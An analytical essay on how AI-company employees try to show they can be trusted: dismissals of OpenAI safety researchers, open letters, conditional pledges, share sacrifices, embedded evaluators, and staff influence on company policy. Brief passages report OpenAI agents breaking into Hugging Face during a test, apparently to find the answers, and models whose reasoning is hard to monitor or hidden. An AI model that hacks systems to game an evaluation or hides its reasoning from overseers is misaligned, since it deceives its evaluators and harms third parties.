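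The researchers' accounts have a different strength: OpenAI could refute them if they were false. It would know whether it gave Balesni permission to speak to Greenblatt, and whether Wang asked for her email access to be removed and reported her mistake within minutes. People inventing a defence would be unwise to include details their former employer could check. OpenAI's public statements have been much vaguer, so they are harder to refute.

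Their denial of the leak to The Information is also plausible because they were trying to get rival companies to agree on limits, and they say the article undermined this work. The three also had less reason to leak in order to raise the alarm, since they were already raising it under their own names.

The two accounts could both be largely true. Suppose 100 employees message outside researchers on Signal against the rules, and the company checks only the phones of its ten strongest critics. It will find ten real violations, all by critics. Each dismissal would have a true reason, but none of the ten would have lost their jobs if they had been less outspoken. There is no public evidence that OpenAI chose whom to question in this way. A leak about monitorability would naturally lead investigators to the people who worked on monitorability, and at OpenAI those people were also prominent critics.

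To tell whether the investigation was fair or selective, an outsider would need to know how many other people OpenAI questioned, what it found on their phones, and whether they kept their jobs. OpenAI calls its policies on outside contacts clear, while the researchers say it was still working them out. A dated copy of the rules as they stood in August might settle that. The rest is harder to settle because, if the disappearing messages are gone, neither side can use them to show whether there was a leak.

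In a letter dated 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, what the three had shared and with whom, why this was a reason for dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They gave OpenAI until 13 November to reply, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Their party was then in the minority and could not force OpenAI to answer. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, so their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

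The three have kept speaking in public. When OpenAI signed its first agreements with embedded evaluators on 16 November, they called the terms a retreat from what Altman had promised, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI has still not said publicly what the wider breach of trust was.

### An earlier case

In April 2024, OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers over an alleged leak. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the safety team responsible for controlling superhuman AI, and Pavel Izmailov had moved from that team to work on reasoning. Early reports, such as Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, did not specify what they had allegedly leaked.

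Two months later, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo calling OpenAI's security inadequate and shared it with board members, after which the company gave him a formal warning. He said the leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had taken to the board led to his dismissal.

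In both the earlier case and the 2026 one, a researcher took a worry to board members, sent outsiders a document that he says contained no secrets, and lost his job after an investigation into leaks. Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI employee, sees a pattern in which the company gives vague explanations and waits for people to forget. Some would add a third case, from January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

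Repeated dismissals of safety staff for leaking should raise an outsider's suspicion, but it is hard to say by how much, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of its researchers, or of the people it dismisses for leaking, are safety staff. The company presumably also dismisses people for leaks who have never spoken about safety. If the two shares were equal, there would be no pattern to explain. There might be one if safety staff made up a tenth of researchers but half of those dismissed, although they also talk to outsiders more than most employees do and so have more chances to break the rules.

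Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI named a specific document when it dismissed him, whereas the company was vague in 2026. The newsletter writer thezvi thinks naming the document made OpenAI look worse, because the offence sounded so minor, and OpenAI may have learned from that. Giving no reason invites suspicion, but a lawyer could reasonably recommend it to avoid ridicule over a small breach, whether or not the dismissal was justified. OpenAI's vagueness in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of a bad motive than it first appears.

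### Why OpenAI struggles to reassure its staff

OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping its evidence private. Publishing it could damage the reputations of the three and lead to a lawsuit. If the breach involved a secret design, a full description might reveal the design.

But as Understanding AI points out, a company that had punished critics would also have strong reasons not to admit it. It too would cite privacy and say that it welcomes debate. Employees can therefore learn very little from OpenAI's reassurances, or from its warm response to the researchers' recommendations. As thezvi notes, OpenAI would have expressed strong support for the recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them.

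The fear can be reasonable even if OpenAI did nothing wrong, because an employee cares about the chance that she will be next. Suppose Ruth would forfeit $1.25 million in unvested shares if her company dismissed her. If she thinks that telling an outside evaluator about a worrying test carries a 1% risk of dismissal, the expected cost to her is $12,500. If three respected colleagues then lose their jobs and she raises her estimate to 10%, the cost rises to $125,000, even though the test is the same and her company may have had excellent grounds for all three dismissals.

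A clear rule would help an employee. If she knew that her colleagues had lost their jobs for using Signal, she could use the company's own system and carry on talking. If she knows only that they broke the company's trust, she can't tell which of her habits are dangerous, and she is safest talking to outsiders as little as possible. So a vague explanation discourages permitted conversations along with forbidden ones. It probably most affects careful people whose jobs require outside contact.

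OpenAI could do several things that would be harder for a vindictive company to imitate. It could publish the rules on outside contact that the three asked for, which thezvi calls a key early test. It could let someone both sides trust read the investigation file and report whether the evidence supported the dismissals, without revealing the evidence. The three might well agree to such a review, since Balesni has invited OpenAI to send them its specific concerns directly. OpenAI could also keep employing and promoting people who criticise it in public, although employees would need a year or two to see whether it had.

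### What silence means now

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. His account is unsurprising, but it is second-hand and he has a grievance. It is also hard to check, because people who are afraid to speak to outsiders are unlikely to tell a reporter so.

According to thezvi, most outsiders who discussed the dismissals believed the researchers, while people at OpenAI did not comment. Some may have been afraid. Others may have known that the company was right but been forbidden to explain why, and many probably knew no more than anyone else. An outsider can't tell these groups apart, so the staff's silence is poor evidence for either account.

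Silence about other matters has also become harder to interpret. In September 2026, Balesni could still post his estimate of the chance of human extinction under his own name. People at the company were evidently willing to complain, so an outsider who saw no complaints about a particular safeguard could reasonably take a little comfort from that. If such posts have become rare since October, the absence of complaints is less reassuring. An outsider can partly check this by counting the named employees who criticised the company in the months before and after the dismissals, allowing for changes in the news, since people also post less when they have less to be upset about.

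She should not put too much weight on the earlier silence either. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. The public heard of these warnings only at the end of September, more than two months after the break-in. OpenAI had not mentioned them when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

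## How do employees try to show that they can be trusted?

When an employee speaks up, her listeners know that her company pays her and may have shaped her views. She can't settle their doubts by saying she is honest, since a dishonest colleague would say the same. So employees have tried things that an insincere person would find harder to copy, such as criticising the company under their own names and helping outsiders check its work.

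### Criticism under one's own name

An employee who publicly criticises her employer risks losing her job. The company can also punish her more quietly by leaving her out of meetings, passing her over for promotion, or no longer approving her interviews. Someone who mainly wanted a comfortable career would avoid these risks, so the criticism is some evidence that she is sincere.

Employees can warn about AI without criticizing their employer. Hubinger was still working at Anthropic when he publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had issued his own warning only a day before Coxon's (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Since senior people in the industry were already talking this way, Hubinger probably risked little by agreeing. Outsiders can learn from his statement what he thinks about AI, but not whether he would oppose his company.

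While at OpenAI, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did. According to thezvi, he was also one of the louder people there raising concerns about how hard it was to monitor the Astra models, a product OpenAI wanted people to buy.

Companies can benefit from tolerating critics. thezvi credits OpenAI with building an open culture partly by letting employees post freely, including one who posts as "roon". Outsiders who see a few outspoken posts may conclude that anyone at the company can say anything, when it may tolerate only harmless remarks. Korbak's post encouraged that conclusion by praising OpenAI for allowing it.

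A commenter whom thezvi quotes recalled that Korbak, Balesni and Wang pushed OpenAI to do better, but defended it when they thought outside criticism was unfair. If so, their criticism deserves more weight, because someone who always attacks a company is as uninformative as someone who always defends it.

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau argue that staff who privately think the race between AI companies is unacceptably dangerous should say so publicly and support a ban on building AGI. An employee who did this would be supporting a ban that would stop her own employer from building it. But a researcher who declines isn't necessarily hiding her views. She may think a ban is politically hopeless, or that governments would run it badly.

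### A letter the bosses signed too

A joint letter spreads the risk among its signers and shows that they share a concern. The largest at AI companies so far is *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the letter calls on Washington to back joint work with other countries on "technical and governance tools" that would let them all set the pace together.

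The letter asks only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. This is milder than the call to slow down that Gold (2026) described in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

An early copy of the open letter listed 1,171 names, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day. Wang later put the total at 1,386, including herself, and Korbak and colleagues count 394 signers from OpenAI. Wang guessed that the signers were 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) gives figures that suggest a smaller share. On the first evening, signers made up 9.8% of the people LinkedIn listed as working at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, or about 4%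 overall. LinkedIn's numbers are rough, and the share depends a lot on whether sales staff are counted.

The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of its other co-founders, as well as Pachocki and Mark Chen, who runs research at OpenAI. Both companies endorsed the letter. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI progress and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment to Gold, and Google did not immediately respond.

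For a researcher at Anthropic, then, signing meant agreeing with her chief executive. Suppose, for illustration, that when the bosses oppose a letter, 20% of worried employees sign it and 1% of unworried ones do. A worried employee is then 20 times as likely to sign as an unworried one. If the bosses support the letter, suppose 60% of worried employees sign and 20% of unworried ones do, which makes a worried employee only three times as likely to sign. The letter gets many more signatures when the bosses support it, but each one is much weaker evidence to an outsider that the signer is worried.

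Some employees may have signed without knowing that their bosses would. Those signatures would be stronger evidence, but the published list starts with the best-known names, so a reader can't identify them.

The letter also addresses its request to the government, so nobody at the companies has to change anything until the government acts. A company that wanted to look careful while racing ahead could easily endorse it. thezvi strongly supports the letter and admires its wording for attracting so many signers. The letter asks for preparation rather than immediate action, avoids the word "pause", and doesn't spell out the danger of extinction.

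As a result, people with very different views could sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment that the world was "locked in a deadly race". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because having a plan would be better than panicking in a crisis. A legislator who saw only their names could not tell that they disagreed.

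The letter shows that concern about losing control of AI extends beyond a few eccentrics and reaches senior management. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, signed partly to make this common knowledge. Outsiders can also hold the signers to what they said.

Anthropic's signers soon faced a harder test over the company's draft federal bill. Wiblin reports that under the draft, the government could stop a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to a single court in Washington and proved an imminent risk. Each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin understands why Anthropic might not want to give a hostile administration more power than that, but he thinks the draft makes it far too hard to stop a reckless company. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite the part of the bill that limits state laws.

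An employee who publicly opposed that draft would have shown more independence than one who signed the July letter, because she would have been opposing her employer. But reading much into earlier silence would be unfair, since Wiblin says Anthropic had been promoting the draft privately, which made it very hard for staff to object.

### Why 1,386 signatures are not 1,386 witnesses

Signatures on a letter are not independent evidence, because most signers haven't investigated the problem separately. If ten engineers study a worrying log and each persuades nine colleagues to sign a letter about it, the letter has 100 names, but only ten signers have looked at the evidence. If those ten misread the log, all 100 are wrong. People also sign because their friends or someone they admire did.

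Personal comments from signers add a little credibility. The copy of *Pacing the Frontier* with 1,171 names had 76 comments, about one for every 15 signers. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock even after three years of working on capability evaluations. His comment is more useful than a bare signature because it shows what his opinion is based on. A legislator could learn more by talking to 20 signers separately and asking what each had seen firsthand.

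A missing signature is even harder to interpret. By the LinkedIn figures, about 96% of staff at the three companies hadn't signed by the first evening. Some presumably disagreed with the letter, but others may have been afraid to sign or unaware of it.

The 2024 letter *A Right to Warn* had only 13 signers, 11 of them current or former employees of OpenAI, according to the New York Post (2024). The Hill reported that six signed anonymously, including some current staff. The letter asked the companies to give up their power to silence and punish critics, while the 2026 letter asked them for no concessions. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record.

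Signing anonymously is less risky than signing by name, but it gives readers less reason to trust the signer. They can't ask her what she has seen or check that she works where she claims to. The missing names did support the letter's complaint, though, since people who felt safe criticising their employer would have had less reason to hide. The signers were also asking for protections that they might benefit from themselves, since even an employee with no fear of AI might want to be harder to fire.

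A current employee's named signature on *A Right to Warn* was probably better evidence of independence than one on *Pacing the Frontier*, because the *Right to Warn* signer was asking her employer for something it had not offered.

### Pledges that take effect only if enough people sign

Employees can also lower the risk of signing by using a conditional pledge, which keeps names hidden until a certain number of people have signed. The page *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a scheme for researchers in which pledges of the form "We will all do X" stay anonymous and inactive until Y people have pledged.

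Suppose Ruth would forfeit $1.25 million in unvested shares if she lost her job. If she is one of five people who sign a critical letter, she might face a 20% chance of dismissal, an expected loss of $250,000. If she is one of 300, her company can hardly dismiss them all, so her chance of dismissal might be 1%, an expected loss of $12,500. The first few people to sign an ordinary letter face the larger risk, so everyone may wait for someone else to start. If the names are published only once 300 people have signed, Ruth either stays unnamed or appears alongside at least 299 others.

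*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal, describes a conditional work stoppage. Researchers would promise to stop making AI more capable for some number of months if enough people at every frontier developer promised the same. They could take leave or work only on safety research. A website would publish a running total of signers for each company without naming the company or the signers.

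This is only a proposal, and it has some serious problems. The website would have to confirm that each person worked at a frontier developer without alerting the employer, and by the proposal's own account there is probably no risk-free way to do so. A leak would expose people who had signed only because they thought they were safe. Many researchers in the United States are foreign, and those on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs. One reader objected that rivals a few months behind would catch up during a long pause unless their researchers joined in.

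People may sign a public letter to impress friends or because their bosses signed it. A secret pledge is better evidence of commitment in this respect, because nobody can see who has signed. But someone who thinks the pledge will never get enough signatures to take effect can sign without expecting to do anything. Joining when 290 of the required 300 people have signed therefore shows more commitment than joining when only 10 have.

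### Saying in advance what would make you leave

An employee can also state the conditions under which she would resign. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed *A Right to Warn*, writes that if he had joined the Manhattan Project to keep Hitler from getting the bomb first, he would want to stop as soon as Hitler was no longer likely to build one. Similarly, an employee who works at her company because a careless rival is close behind could promise to leave if the rival drops out of the race.

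An employee who makes a conditional promise sacrifices something only if the condition is met and she keeps her word. If she plans to break the promise, she risks only embarrassment. Outsiders therefore learn the most about whether she can be trusted when the condition is met.

In 2018, Google DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes trying to get colleagues to honour the pledge when the Pentagon was seeking AI contracts without such limits. He reasoned that Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, would have to quit if Google agreed to such a contract.

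Turner, a research scientist at Google, collected about 250 signatures asking Dean to oppose the company's deal with the Pentagon. He also found several senior employees who indicated that they would take a stand with Google's chief executive if Dean did. But in April 2026 Google signed a contract that let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no power to veto the government's decisions. Turner resigned, while Dean and Hassabis stayed.

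The pledge contained nothing about resigning. A signer could also argue that selling a general AI system to an army isn't the same as supporting autonomous weapons. Turner rejects this argument, but the wording allowed it. Pledges often fail this way because the person who made the promise also decides whether it now applies.

Dean left Google in August to start a company. Turner counts this as honouring the pledge, though he acknowledges that nothing public connects it with the Pentagon deal. Dean said he and his co-founders wanted the fun and freedom of a startup. A departure more than three months later, for a different stated reason, is weak evidence that the pledge influenced him.

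Turner's sincerity is easier to believe, since he left without another job and turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. His criticism of Dean is less certain. He infers that Dean probably never threatened to leave because the contract lacks binding limits, but Dean might have threatened to leave and still failed to get them. Turner also tells readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations and should weigh them accordingly.

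A broken pledge surely makes the next one less believable. An employee who wants her pledge to be believed should name a deadline and an event that outsiders can see. For example, she could pledge to resign within 30 days if the company drops its promise to publish safety reports. A pledge to resign if the company "becomes reckless" is too vague, because she can always decide that it hasn't quite happened. A condition about confidential test results is not much better, because outsiders would never know if she broke her word.

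Even a well-written condition for resigning has drawbacks for reform. If Ruth keeps her promise, her company loses an internal critic just when it is behaving worst. Managers who find her a nuisance would also know what would make her resign.

### Shares

Listeners who suspect that an employee is protecting the value of her shares may want to know how many she owns. She can easily tell them, but they usually can't check the figure, and experiments suggest that disclosing a conflict of interest can lead advisers to give worse advice.

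Promising to give the shares away is more convincing, especially if the promise is legally binding, as it was for the Anthropic employee who pledged half of their equity to charity. But suppose Ruth owns $2 million of shares and pledges half. If the price doubles, she and her chosen charities each gain $1 million. If she pledges everything, the charities gain $2 million and she gains nothing, but she still has an unselfish reason to want a higher price.

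An employee who pledges to donate her shares also still has a reason to keep her job, because she can't donate shares that never vest. She would be more independent if she sold her shares as soon as they vested and donated the cash, since she would then have no stake in their later price. But employees of a private company often can't sell their shares when they like.

Giving up shares altogether is the hardest of these signals to fake. Coxon did it by leaving before any of his shares vested, but an employee who wants to stay can't do the same. She could ask to be paid only in cash, but she would still depend on the company for her salary.

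### Evidence that others can check

Published evidence can show that a warning is correct, which none of these sacrifices can do. Publishing it usually takes months of work and the employer's permission, and others may then find a mistake in it.

Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta and a professor at Berkeley, supported her signature on *Pacing the Frontier* with results from CyberGym and ExploitGym, two sets of tests that measure whether AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Outsiders don't have to rely on her word alone, because OpenAI also ran ExploitGym on its own models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's models were taking this test when they broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers. The incident was embarrassing for OpenAI, which had no reason to embarrass itself to support a researcher at Meta.

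Publishing an argument can also help employees show that they can be trusted. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of a widely read paper arguing that companies should preserve their ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. It is a position paper, so readers have to judge its reasoning rather than repeat an experiment. But they started it before joining OpenAI, as Korbak and colleagues mention in their letter, so neither OpenAI's pay nor anger at being dismissed can explain why they came to hold this view.

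Turner had written a 25-page proposal for limits and oversight on military AI contracts, and after leaving Google he published a general version on his website. Readers can look at the proposal and decide whether a company could reasonably have adopted it, though they can't check what he said to Dean over lunch.

Publication helps least on the subjects insiders know most about. If Ruth's finding concerns an unreleased model, no university can repeat her test, and her company may not let her publish it.

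### Letting outsiders in

Outside evaluators can examine things that a company won't publish. Suppose Ruth says that a model hides its reasoning in 5% of tests, and her company says the rate is 1%. An evaluator who runs 200 tests should find about ten cases if Ruth is right and about two if the company is. Finding ten would be almost impossible at a rate of 1%, so a few days of testing could show who is right without anyone having to trust Ruth.

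An ordinary employee can't give evaluators access, but she can argue for it, and once they arrive she can show them where to look. An employee who was exaggerating would have little reason to do either.

The best-known case so far is the Hugging Face investigation, for which OpenAI chose to admit METR and Redwood Research for six days. Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation was unprecedented and that close communication with the evaluators was essential for building trust. They describe the work as one of their proudest achievements at OpenAI and say it helped alert the world to the state of frontier AI. Helping evaluators can evidently put an employee's job at risk, since Korbak, who was METR's technical contact, says OpenAI cited his communication with the evaluators when it dismissed him.

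In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to have evaluators work inside the companies on a continuing basis. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed on 12 September to giving them ongoing access like that of employees. An evaluator with this access could follow a model through its development instead of arriving after an accident, get to know the staff, and learn which questions to ask.

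These arrangements are voluntary, so each company can choose whom it invites and negotiate what they see. Anthropic's October agreement with METR, for example, lets staff withhold information that the company considers too likely to leak, such as model architectures. There are good security reasons for this exception, but it might make an evaluator slow to learn of an architectural change like the one that made OpenAI's Astra harder to monitor.

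OpenAI's first agreements followed on 16 November. The three dismissed researchers complain that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. They have an obvious grievance, but outsiders can check the complaint by comparing the contracts with what he said.

The terms on publication matter as much as those on access. Outsiders need to know whether an evaluator can publish a damaging finding without the company's consent, how long the company can delay it, and whether the company can end the contract afterwards. An evaluator who has full access but isn't allowed to disclose her findings can still warn managers, but she can't do much for an employee's credibility with the public.

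Embedded evaluators also depend on the staff around them. According to thezvi's account of the dismissals, such arrangements work only if safety researchers have clear lines of trust with both executives and evaluators. An employee who fears for her job may answer an evaluator's questions accurately but volunteer nothing else.

### Which devices are hardest to fake?

This ranking starts with the hardest. It assumes that each device is used well, and the order of neighbouring rows is debatable.

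| Device | What an insincere employee would have to do | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Helping outside evaluators who have good access and can publish | Mislead experts who can see the same logs | Claims about models, and some claims about the company |
| Publishing tests that others can repeat | Publish results that may fail when someone repeats them | Claims about models |
| Giving up valuable shares | Lose the money for good | Her sincerity |
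| Resigning when a stated condition comes true | Lose her job and unvested shares | Her sincerity, and the value of her promises |
| Making specific, named criticisms that the employer dislikes | Risk her job and promotion | Her independence |
| Signing a letter that the employer opposes | Share a smaller risk with colleagues | Her independence |
| Promising to donate shares, or to act if a condition is met | Very little until the promise falls due, unless it is legally binding | Her intentions |
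| Signing a letter that the employer supports, or disclosing shares | Almost nothing | That she is willing to be associated with a view |

Checkable evidence supports a claim better than financial sacrifice does, because a check can expose a false claim however much its author gave up for it. But checkable evidence is available for fewer kinds of claim. An evaluator can confirm Ruth's figure for hidden reasoning, but not her belief that she does more good by staying.

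The details can also greatly raise or lower a signal's ranking. A donation pledge that a court would enforce is harder to fake than vague criticism on social media. An evaluator ranks near the bottom if the company chooses them, gives them access for a week and can stop them from publishing.

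## What have employees changed at AI developers while staying?

Outsiders can partly judge whether staying does any good by looking at what employees have achieved so far. A company that changed course after its staff protested might have done so anyway, so judging each case requires guessing what the company would have done if no employee had objected.

### Google and the Pentagon

The best-known success is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the project, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

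Staff pressure was probably the main reason Google gave up the contract, since the company had defended it until the protests grew. But outside academics had protested too, and the contract was small by Google's standards. Other contractors carried on the work, so the employees changed Google's conduct much more than the Pentagon's.

Their victory lasted nearly seven years, until Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025. In April 2026, Google signed the Pentagon contract that Turner and about 250 colleagues had opposed. In *AI #166*, thezvi writes that Google even agreed to change or remove safety barriers on request, although it faced no deadline or pressure to sign.

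The government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to CNA's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Employees at several companies signed letters during this and other disputes with the government in 2026. Anthropic's leaders had already risked a great deal to defend the strict limits that some staff wanted, so the refusal is weak evidence of staff power. Staff may have had more influence afterwards, when the company was looking for a deal and its researchers made one harder to reach. At Google, the leadership wanted the contract, and the employees' letter failed.

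### OpenAI's change of politics

In spring 2026 OpenAI supported a bill in Illinois that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Employees complained about this to the company's global affairs team. They also complained about Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigned against candidates who favoured strict AI rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given it $25 million. At a tense meeting in May, staff pressed Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs, about OpenAI's connection with the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

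Within weeks, OpenAI stopped supporting the liability bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. It later backed a California bill on independent audits, though only at the last moment.

The timing suggests that the staff had some influence, but Lehane's strategy of "reverse federalism" is a good alternative explanation. Under this strategy, similar laws in a few large states would set the pattern for a federal one. A company that expects regulation anyway may prefer this to fifty different sets of rules. Leading the Future also changed its position, endorsing New York's AI safety law after spending millions against the politician who sponsored it. A sister group endorsed SB 315 after it passed. OpenAI's researchers don't work for either group, so the politics of AI may have shifted for everyone. Or the groups may have been following OpenAI, in which case the researchers had more influence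 than they knew.

Brockman's cancelled donation is better documented. Leading the Future had said that he and his wife would give another $25 million in 2026, and told The New York Times in February to expect it by the end of March, but the money didn't come. In June, Brockman told staff on Slack that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). He never announced the decision publicly.

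Executives rarely mention the effect on their staff so plainly, and *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the employees. But Brockman was writing to the people he had upset, so he had a reason to stress their feelings. He had also missed the March date before the meeting in May, so either he already had doubts for other reasons or earlier complaints from staff had reached him. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) attributes the decision to an intense backlash, without singling out employees. A rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, credited pressure from both inside and outside the company. OpenAI employees said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for that rival, but Brockman had already told them his decision.

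The decision also did little harm to Leading the Future. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given it $50 million, and in October the group was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

Employees may have overrated another concession. On 1 June, OpenAI responded to researchers' requests by publishing a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. One researcher was pleased that he and his colleagues could now show it to congressional staff. But according to a policy strategist quoted in Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, congressional offices routinely said "OpenAI wants" and then described what Leading the Future wanted. The director of Leading the Future's sister group had also told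 Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his funders, which OpenAI denies. People outside the company could see more easily than the researchers whether the statement changed anything in Congress.

### The letter that restored a chief executive

The strongest display of employee power at an AI company came at OpenAI in November 2023, though it had little to do with safety staff. After the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, about 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and they threatened to leave if it refused. Altman was back within days.

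The staff's threat to leave was believable because they had somewhere to go. Microsoft's chief executive had announced that Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees would join Microsoft, and news of the letter came less than seven hours later, according to the timestamps in The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. If nearly everyone had left together, the board would have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Investors also wanted Altman back, so the employees didn't win alone, but it is hard to see how the investors could have forced the board to reinstate him without the employees.

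The signatures are much weaker evidence of what employees thought of Altman. Nearly 800 employees stood to profit from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Some may have signed because people would have noticed if their names were missing. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although he sat on the board that removed Altman and had said he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI" (Fortune, 2025).

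Several of the OpenAI employees most worried about safety apparently did not sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Sam Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* names Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Cullen O'Keefe, although Leike did call on the board to resign. All four had left by the following May. Employees' collective leverage can work against the safety staff among them, and here it overrode the only body that could dismiss the chief executive.

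### Computing power for the superalignment team

Leike and Sutskever led superalignment, OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI. In July 2023, OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The two leaders were about as well placed as employees could be to get what was promised, because the promise was public and Sutskever was a co-founder who sat on the board at the time.

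Even so, when Leike resigned in May 2024, he said that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about priorities for quite some time. OpenAI closed the team that week and said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that they needed to "keep elevating our safety work", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

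OpenAI might say that it had not yet broken the promise. Suppose it had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and so owed the team 20 units over four years. At an even pace, the team would have received about 4 units by the time OpenAI closed it ten months later. But the promise set no pace, so the company could have planned to deliver most of the 20 near the end. Employees who win a promise like this should ask for a schedule, because without one they can't show that the company is behind until it is too late to matter.

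Sutskever's part in removing Altman may also have reduced goodwill toward the team. If so, the team's treatment is weaker evidence of how a safety team less involved in that conflict would have fared. At least eight employees known for their concern about safety left OpenAI in the first months of 2024. Fortune (2024) noted that many dozens of others were still working on safety, and asked whether they felt able to speak out.

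### Warnings about security

OpenAI employees began warning about weak security before the company released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November 2026. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared store, so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. It also did not regularly review the security of internal tools such as sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers test new models. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

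Aschenbrenner warned OpenAI board members in a 2023 memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". According to his account, as summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he went to the board only after the company did not respond and a serious security incident followed.

OpenAI hired a new head of information security in October 2024, restricted access to sensitive work, and says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. In August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security. This was the month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and after outside researchers had used a rival's model to get into employees' ChatGPT accounts and some internal systems. The break-ins explain the timing of that move much better than warnings that were by then several years old.

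The warnings may still have helped. A manager who suddenly has hundreds of engineers to assign needs to know what to fix, and people who have complained about the code store since 2022 can tell him. An employee who loses an argument can therefore influence the response to an accident, though she can't honestly claim to have prevented the accident.

The five people are anonymous, and anyone whose warnings OpenAI acted on promptly had less reason to call a reporter. The five people's complaints still seem credible, because the later break-ins exposed the kind of weaknesses they described. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and is among the most targeted organisations in the world.

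### Anthropic's pause pledge and its draft bill

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind. A new version in February 2026 removed that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer promise to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This case is better evidence that worried employees don't guarantee a strict policy than that they asked for one and lost. Anthropic probably employs more people who worry about catastrophe, for its size, than any other frontier developer. But if staff fought the change, little of the fight became public. Some may well have supported it, because they thought that a pause by Anthropic alone would only give the lead to a less careful developer. Anthropic did delay a large training run later that year without any pledge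 requiring it.

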